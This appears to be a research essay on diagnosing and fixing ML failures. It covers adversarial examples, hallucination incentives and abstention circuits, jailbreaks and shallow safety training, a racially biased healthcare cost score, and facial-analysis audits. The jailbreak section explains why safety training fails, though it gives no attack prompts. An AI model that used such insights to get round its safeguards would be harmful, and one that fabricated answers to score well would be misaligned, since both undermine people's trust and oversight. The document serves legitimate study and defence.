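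They also tested the idea on real handwritten digits, using simple linear classifiers. The standard classifier gave weight to features that were only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored features below a certain strength. Giving a standard classifier only the more strongly related features also made it robust, without adversarial training. Adding weaker features made it more accurate but easier to fool. This is better evidence of a root cause than the theorem, because changing the suspected cause changed the failure. But handwritten digits and linear classifiers are much simpler than photographs and deep networks.

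The theory would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that an altered image that fools one network often fools another. Two networks that learn from similar data will probably rely on many of the same weak features.

Evidence from larger networks is consistent with a trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. By one of its fitted formulas, the change an attacker needs is about two-thirds smaller for a network with 80% accuracy than for one with 60%. The paper cites a concurrent proof in a simple setting, evidently the one by Tsipras and colleagues, as a technical explanation. However, the networks also differ in design, so the comparison can't show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

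The main reply, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), found that images from different categories in standard datasets differ by more than the small changes attackers usually make. In principle, a classifier could therefore label all of those images correctly and keep each label the same under any such change. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which produce classifiers that either aren't smooth enough or don't work well enough on new images.

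Humans seem to be another counterexample, since they recognize photographs and are not fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current networks may still depend on such features for their accuracy.

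The two sides are partly answering different questions. The distance between images shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it with a limited number of training images. The theorem can't show that finding one is hopeless, because nobody has shown that photographs meet its assumptions. RobustBench's leading models are highly accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that the trade-off is at least much weaker than in the artificial problem.

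Researchers have used the idea of a trade-off, but its practical effect is hard to separate from the work they were already doing. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) treats the trade-off as a significant finding of several studies, including the one by Tsipras and colleagues. TRADES, a training method from 2019, lets designers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Adversarial training came before the theorem, and Mądry worked on both. The theory helped explain why adversarial training, which already worked, also reduced ordinary accuracy. It also gave researchers a distinction between robust and fragile features that they could test in laboratory experiments.

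### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers separate explanations of hallucination for the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding better answers. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

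"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proved that pretraining can produce false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. The proof compares how often a model writes false statements with how often it misclassifies statements when someone uses its probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and false ones. If there are many more possible false statements than valid ones, the error rate for writing is at least about twice the error rate for sorting. For example, a model that can't distinguish real birthdays from invented ones will sort about half of them wrongly, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

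Birthdays are hard for a model to predict because they follow no pattern. A model can work out the spelling of a new word from other words, but not a stranger's birthday from other people's. If it hasn't seen the date, it can only guess or decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model is missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

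The full theorem includes several corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *g*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *g*, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. With *s* = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus *g*. With one million examples, it is at least about 8% minus *g*, so the 20% figure is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

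A model can avoid these errors by making *g* large. For instance, it could answer "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate the training text poorly. Pretraining normally keeps *g* small, because a model with a large *g* could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore think hallucination is inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

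Rare facts are only one cause of hallucination. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and got the right answer, 1. The word itself contained all the necessary information, so DeepSeek-V3 needed a better way to count. Models can also repeat mistakes from their training text. Hallucination therefore has no single root cause, and a remedy for one kind may leave the others unchanged.

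Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the result on rare facts in 2024, and Miao and Kearns built on it with an empirical study of how hallucination relates to calibration and to facts seen once.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because it gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this rule, because a guess with even a tiny chance of being right has an expected score above zero.

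Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer. When errors are free, answering earns an average of 0.6 points and declining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better by declining. With that penalty, answering pays only when the model is more than 75% confident. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the break-even level of confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

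The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Accuracy alone hides this difference in errors, but these results don't show that scoring caused o4-mini to guess, since the models may differ in many other ways.

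Kalai and colleagues also checked the scoring of ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ten is a small sample, though popular benchmarks are the relevant ones if the concern is what developers compete on.

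The mathematics describes a test-taker that maximizes its score. It doesn't show how closely companies train models to maximize these scores, or how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. Researchers at OpenAI are in a good position to know how developers respond to benchmarks. But the explanation shifts some responsibility from the companies that train models to the people who design public tests, even though a company can reward its own model for admitting uncertainty whatever the public tests reward.

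### Changing the scoring

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, meaning that each question includes the rules for scoring the answer. A question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's entrance exam for engineering schools and earlier versions of the American SAT.

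Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because different uses call for different levels of caution. A wrong guess may be harmless in brainstorming but do serious harm in a legal filing. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model will do well under one hidden rule and a bold model under another. Stating it lets one model adjust to each rule, and researchers can then check whether the model answers more selectively as the penalty rises.

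Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the benchmarks that developers already use. They argue that adding new hallucination tests won't be enough if hundreds of other tests still reward guessing. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Letting a model search documents or the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know".

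If companies do train models to do well on these tests, changing the scoring would address a root cause of unnecessary guessing, but it wouldn't give a model the facts it lacks. A lawyer who asked for supporting cases might then learn that the model couldn't find any, which is much better than receiving an invented one.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, agree that right-or-wrong grading encourages models to fabricate answers, but they dispute that hallucination is avoidable. They argue that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. In their main proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, do the same for the second question and the second model, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

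This contradicts Kalai and colleagues less than it seems to, because the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know," which asserts nothing false. Mohsin and colleagues' second argument uses problems that no program can solve in every case, such as whether another program will ever stop running, and allows the model to answer only yes or no. Their proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model must make things up.

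One of their stronger claims also has a faulty proof. To show that each model fails on infinitely many questions, they match question *k* with the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder after dividing *k* by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so they match each model with only one question. Listing every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

In 2026, *Nature* published a version of Kalai and colleagues' work under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new title emphasizes scoring, but the supplement still contains the proof of the result about facts seen once.

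Some newer tests do penalize errors. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. But it is a separate test, and Kalai and colleagues want the established ones to change. Maintainers of those tests have a reason to hesitate, because results under a new scoring rule wouldn't be comparable with results developers have already published.

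## Experiments that looked for causes

In 2019, researchers found that a health care algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were because its developers had trained it to predict medical costs. A version that predicted both health and cost removed most of the disparity. No other experiment in the four areas identified and removed a cause so clearly. Experiments on adversarial examples point to at least two causes, but the best fix is still adversarial training, which predates both findings. Researchers have also used diagnoses of hallucination and jailbreaks to build fixes, which reduce these failures but don't eliminate them.

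### A health care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

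The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients incurred about $1,800 a year less in medical costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they received less care. The developers' decision to use cost as a stand-in for need therefore caused the disparity.

To measure the effect of this choice, Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a program without the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. They then trained new models on the same data, one to predict total costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

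| Share of Black patients in the top group | Based on cost | Based on health |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated replacement of patients | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Newly trained models | 14.1% | 26.7% |

The simulation's figures are better known, but it relies on information about who turned out to be ill, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. In the second comparison, the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled. This is better evidence about the cause because only the predicted quantity changed.

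The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The manufacturer and the researchers together tried a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%. These were calculations on past records, so they don't show how many patients would have become healthier.

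Separate cutoffs for each group would have worked less well because the score would still have ranked patients within each group by cost. The cutoffs could have raised the share of Black patients selected to any level the hospital wanted, but a very sick patient with small bills would still have ranked below a healthier one with large bills. Changing the predicted quantity corrects that order and also helps white patients who get little care.

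The new objective doesn't explain why Black patients received less care. It fixes the root cause of scores that overlook sick people with low medical bills, but it is only a patch for the broader class of failures that includes every harm from unequal access to medicine.

### The first explanation of adversarial examples

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If **x** is the image, **w** the list of weights and **η** the change to the image, then

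**w** · (**x** + **η**) = **w** · **x** + **w** · **η**

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by raising pixels with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. With *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, this changes the weighted total by ε*mn*. If ε is 0.01 and *m* is 0.1, the total changes by 0.01 with 10 pixel values. With 150,000, about as many as in a typical input to an image classifier, it changes by 150, even though the change to each pixel is invisible.

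Designers build deep networks from nearly linear components because these are easy to train, although the networks as a whole aren't linear. If a network behaves almost linearly around each image, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it usually did. Their explanation also covered why simple linear models are vulnerable, which the earlier theories had not.

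The one-step method was fast enough to use during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but finding each one took too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with the faster method and reduced its error on altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, so the benefit came from using the most harmful changes. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and a stronger attack would probably have fooled the network more often.

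Later tests counted against the explanation. It implied that an image and its altered version would usually lie in one region where the network behaves as a single linear function, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Classifiers that were less linear overall weren't more robust either, as the failure of thermometer encoding had already suggested.

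Adversarial training remained in use after the linear theory that had made it practical fell out of favor. Madry and colleagues' version searches for adversarial examples in repeated steps, so it doesn't require the network to be linear over the whole distance between the original input and the altered one.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem had suggested another cause, the weak features that an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who included several of the same researchers, tested this idea on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature *f* useful if it is correlated with the correct label *y*, which with two categories means that the average of *y* · *f*(**x**) is above zero. A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays above zero when an attacker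 makes the worst allowed change to each image, and *non-robust* if it doesn't.

Their main experiment used the CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a wrong category for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next one on the list, so that every dog became a frog.
3. They altered the image slightly until the classifier put it in the wrong category. To a person, it still looked like a dog.
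4. They labeled the altered image with the wrong category.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person who learned from such a collection would call dogs frogs. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful about real frogs. But it did much better than the 10% that guessing would achieve. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger set of photographs, which they had sorted into nine groups of animals:

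| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next category as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing evidence that the alterations contain real information about the categories. With random labels, a small alteration can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new category, and the second classifier could learn from those. When every dog is labeled a frog, a classifier that relied on visible features would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The second classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations.

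Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence that adversarial examples fool several networks because the networks share these features. They trained five kinds of network on the mislabeled images. The kinds that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Removing fragile features from the data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the suspected cause. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training and presumably relied on robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until this network's internal response matched its response to the original. The new image should then contain the robust features of the original and little else that was useful. They trained an ordinary classifier on the new images, without any adversarial training:

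| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a weak attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the data made the classifier much harder to fool, so part of the cause seems to be in the data. But adversarial training did better in every column of the table, and the filtered images can't replace it because making them requires a network that has already been adversarially trained.

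The notebook entry *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, last updated in 2025) treats fragile features as real but expresses less confidence that classifiers trained on the filtered images would withstand new attacks. Two later teams found that they mostly don't. Li, Wang and colleagues attacked such classifiers with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) and measured only limited robustness. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues let attacks change each color value by up to 8, as RobustBench does. Accuracy under attack was 2.0% after training on filtered images and 61.6% after adversarial training.

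Li and colleagues take this result as a sign that the data are not the only source of the weakness. But Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the filtered images had gone back to using fragile features. They argue that the filter never fully removed the suspected cause, so the result doesn't rule that cause out.

One reason may be that fragile and robust features are hard to separate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a filter that keeps the cat in an image will also keep the whiskers that fragile features respond to.

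### Some adversarial examples are bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are bugs, although the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper had led many readers to think that none are. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but did not fool ten others trained on the same task. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples.

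Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with wrong labels. A new classifier trained on ordinary adversarial examples got 23.7% of normal images right. One trained on the special examples got 2.5% right and put 75.9% of images in the next category on the list, as a person would have after the same training. The alterations in the special examples contained no useful information about the categories.

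Nakkiran also built a problem without any fragile features, in which a classifier had to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple rule can classify these images correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. But after he gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a network until it had memorized them, changes of 0.01 per pixel could make it misclassify almost every image. Stopping the training early prevented this.

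In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough as long as some do. This reply is reasonable, and it makes the disagreement partly about what proportion of adversarial examples come from useful features.

Crawford and colleagues measured those proportions. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an alteration that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. They counted the alteration as a bug if it hardly affected the copies. When the attacker could change each color value by only 1, about 64% of the successful adversarial examples were bugs. With changes of up to 8, only 0.2% were. Bugs seem to be easier to reach, but fragile features account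 for nearly all successful examples when the attacker can make larger changes.

They then tested a remedy for bugs called sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Against the weakest attack, the share of bugs fell from 64% to 28% and accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But an attacker using fragile features still needed changes of about the same size, whereas adversarial training made the required changes about four times as large. The remedy made no difference against the strongest attack. A fix can remove one cause and hardly affect the overall failure if a second cause remains.

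### Do fragile features have a deeper cause?

Li and colleagues question whether fragile features are real features. They trained networks on them using three methods that don't need labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image, and then tested how well the networks' internal responses could be used for classification. In the worst case, networks trained on fragile features reached 31% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are more like shortcuts that help with one kind of training.

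This test is stricter than the original claim requires, because a shortcut that works only for classifiers can still be the reason classifiers fail. But the result matters for anyone looking for a fix, since it suggests that the way researchers train networks contributes to the problem.

A newer proposal, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), places the cause inside the network. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their combined effect can outweigh the feature that matters.

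Gorton and Lewis tested this on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them together and generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. They found indirect signs of the same effect in a larger image classifier, but nobody can directly change the overlap in a network of that size, so the best test of the explanation is not yet possible. They say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

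### Familiar names and invented facts

Research on hallucination has moved faster from explanation to intervention because researchers can now change individual parts of a language model's internal activity while it runs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of thing. They found some features that respond to well-known athletes, films, cities and songs, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones.

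Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the model decline to answer questions about famous people. Strengthening the one for familiar names made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have said it didn't know. The researchers had found these features in a model before it was trained as an assistant, and the same features controlled the assistant's refusals, so the later training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

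*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model said it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, it said that Batkin played chess.

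A hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, but the model lacks the fact in question. For example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. This mechanism adds a step to Kalai and colleagues' account, in which a model that lacks a fact has to guess or decline. But Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

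These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers could switch the failure on and off. They are less useful as fixes, because strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names would prevent some made-up answers but also make the model refuse questions it can answer.

### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model chooses between answering and admitting that it can't. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word a score. They defined a margin for each question *x*:

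Δ(*x*) = (highest score of a word that begins an answer) − (highest score of a word that begins an admission of ignorance)

A margin Δ(*x*) of zero or more indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what models did 97.6% of the time. The team tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which ones they should decline. But on average, it was still zero or more for 27% of unanswerable questions.

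To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part of a model and trained the gates to improve its decisions about whether to answer or abstain. One training run also pushed all the gates toward open, and another pushed them toward closed. Parts whose gates resisted this push probably mattered, and they made up a median of 5.2% of all parts. Those that favored answering tended to come early in the model's processing. Those that favored abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier ones' effect.

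Making the abstaining parts up to three times stronger reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. This is hardly better than telling the model to be more cautious. Even when the researchers made these parts a thousand times stronger, some unsupported answers remained. Surprisingly, when they removed the answering parts, models mostly switched from abstaining to answering. Those parts evidently also help a model distinguish the two kinds of question.

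Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate program to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins did. The gain averaged 6.9 points on two sets of questions the program had not been trained on.

Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the reported averages imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The circuit may also matter less than the headline result suggests, because HaMI, an earlier detector that reads a model's internal activity without locating a circuit, averaged about 79% in the same comparison. A program that read the same number of parts from outside the circuit did no better than the model's own margin, so the circuit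 contains the relevant information, but other methods can find much of it too.

The separate program fits the definition of a patch because the underlying model still tends to answer. It also addresses only questions that have no answer. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the misread court decisions that Magesh and colleagues found.

### Why safety training fails

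In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails to prevent jailbreaks. The first is that a model's goals conflict. Developers train it both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. The second is that safety training generalizes less widely than the model's abilities. A model learns from an enormous variety of text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of request, so it may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse.

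Wei and colleagues used the explanations to design new test prompts for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Combinations of these prompts succeeded for more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including every request in a set the developers had used to find weaknesses. The second explanation also fits their finding that some prompts failed on an older, weaker model that couldn't interpret them.

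Accurate predictions are useful evidence, but the team could not retrain GPT-4, for example with broader safety training, to see whether the failures went away. They argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem and that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This is sensible advice, but developers would still have to work out what to build.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a narrower explanation. They compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training and found that the two differed mainly in the first few words of their replies. When the researchers made a model without safety training begin its reply with the opening words of a refusal, it became nearly as safe as the trained one. Safety training had apparently taught models how to start a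 refusal but little about what to do if a reply started badly.

To address the weakness they had identified in shallow training, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply starts to go along with a harmful request and then stops and refuses. In the test closest to that weakness, the rate of harmful replies fell from about 42% to about 3%. Against an automated method for finding jailbreaks, it fell from about 36% to 18%. The smaller drop suggests that shallow training is one cause among several. The tests used existing attacks, so attacks designed to defeat this training might succeed more often.

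*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) applies the same diagnosis without retraining the model. Safety training ties refusals closely to a marker that comes just before each reply. Inserting that marker again partway through a reply usually made the tested models refuse.

### Where a diagnosis led to a better fix

One way to judge a diagnosis is to ask whether researchers would have built the same fix without it:

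| Failure | Suspected cause | Fix | Did the fix depend on the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the health care score | Cost as a stand-in for need | Predict health as well | Yes |
| Adversarial examples | Fragile features and bugs | Adversarial training | Only partly, and on an explanation that later failed |
| Hallucination | Weak, late signals to abstain | A program that reads the circuit | Yes, but a method without the circuit does nearly as well |
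| Jailbreaks | Safety training that affects only the first words | Training to recover from a bad start | Yes |

The health care score was probably the easiest to fix because predicting costs was only a convenient way for hospitals to find sick patients. In the other three areas, the suspected cause is also useful. Fragile features help a classifier recognize ordinary photographs, and the tendencies to answer questions and follow instructions make a chatbot helpful. Researchers can't simply remove these, so their fixes tend to reduce one kind of error but increase another.

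Access to data and models also limited what researchers could test. Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, so they could compare what the score predicted with what the hospital cared about. Nobody can make that comparison for COMPAS, because the data record arrests instead of crimes. Wei and colleagues could send prompts to GPT-4 but could not change its training. Qi and colleagues used models with public weights, so they could test their remedy.

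More explanatory research doesn't seem to have led to better fixes. Adversarial examples have attracted more theories and more careful experiments than the health care score did. Those experiments have shown why some fixes disappoint, such as the filtered images and the training method that removes only bugs, but they have not yet produced a fix that works better than adversarial training.

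## What companies changed after public failures

In 2015, Google Photos labeled two Black people as gorillas. Google stopped the app from using the label, and eight years later it still could not find gorillas in a test collection that contained them. Companies that did badly in a 2018 audit of facial analysis software made deeper repairs, at least on the task the auditors tested. Larger collections of incidents suggest that companies seldom explain publicly what went wrong. They probably also make many repairs that journalists never hear about, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company fixed a cause or only hid a symptom.

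### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In May 2015, Google released Photos, which used software to label the people, animals and objects in users' pictures. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labeled him and a friend as gorillas. Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people, according to two former employees quoted in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They also said Google had not asked enough employees to try the app before release.

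Google apologized, promised a fix and blocked the label. To check on the promised fix, The New York Times collected 44 pictures and searched them with several companies' apps. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but the only primates it found were lemurs. It returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them.

The software can probably recognize a gorilla. Google Lens, a related product that searches the web with a photo, responded to a picture of a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Google seems to be suppressing the word, which is a clear example of a patch.

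Blocking the gorilla label may still be a sensible patch. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, also supported removing it, at least for a while. Few people need to search for gorillas, and the app has so many users that even very rare errors will affect someone. If the software processed a billion pictures of Black people and mislabeled one in ten million as gorillas, it would make that insulting mistake 100 times. Blocking the label immediately reduces that number to zero, which better training data might never do.

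Google may also have worked on the cause, since the spokesman said it had diversified its image datasets. But nobody outside the company can check whether that helped while the app blocks the label. Google may have changed the app since 2023.

Other Google software continued to make similar errors. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, tested cartoon characters in Google Vision, an online labeling service. Darkening a character's skin usually made the service label the character an animal. In 2020, the same service had labeled a thermometer a "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and a "tool" when testers lightened the hand. Google responded by showing "gun" only when the software's confidence score was very high. A stricter threshold removes some wrong labels and some correct ones, but the software still scores the object higher as a gun when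 the hand is dark. Kayser-Bril concluded that Google had apparently not dealt with the root cause, though a handful of images can't show how common these errors were.

Apple Photos failed to find the same primates in The New York Times' test. Apple declined to comment, but it may have blocked the labels to avoid an embarrassment like Google's. If so, Google's publicized failure led a competitor to apply the same patch.

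### Facial analysis after Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began the Gender Shades project as a master's thesis at MIT in 2016, after having trouble with face detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In 2018, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photo. They tested the products on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

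Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. They also added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, Gender Shades | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
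| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies that Gender Shades named all released new versions within seven months, and their largest improvements were for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, did not do as well, which suggests that the improvements were not simply part of an industry-wide trend. These two companies serve as a rough comparison group, which most before-and-after evidence on publicized failures lacks.

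The comparison is rough because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates on these portraits before, so both companies could have started out worse and improved just as much as the named companies. IBM's remaining error on darker-skinned women was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, so being named did not guarantee a thorough repair. Because the auditors used the same portraits in both audits, a company could also have improved more on those faces than on others.

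Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, genders and ages. That sounds like it fixed a root cause, since having too few examples of a group could plausibly cause errors on that group. One way to check is to look at other tasks, because a company that had corrected a general shortage of darker-skinned women in its data should also have become better at tasks such as guessing their ages.

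### The smallest gaps were where auditors had looked

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested several tasks at once. They collected 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, with equal numbers of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019, they ran the pictures through software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the group each product handled best and the group it handled worst:

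| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
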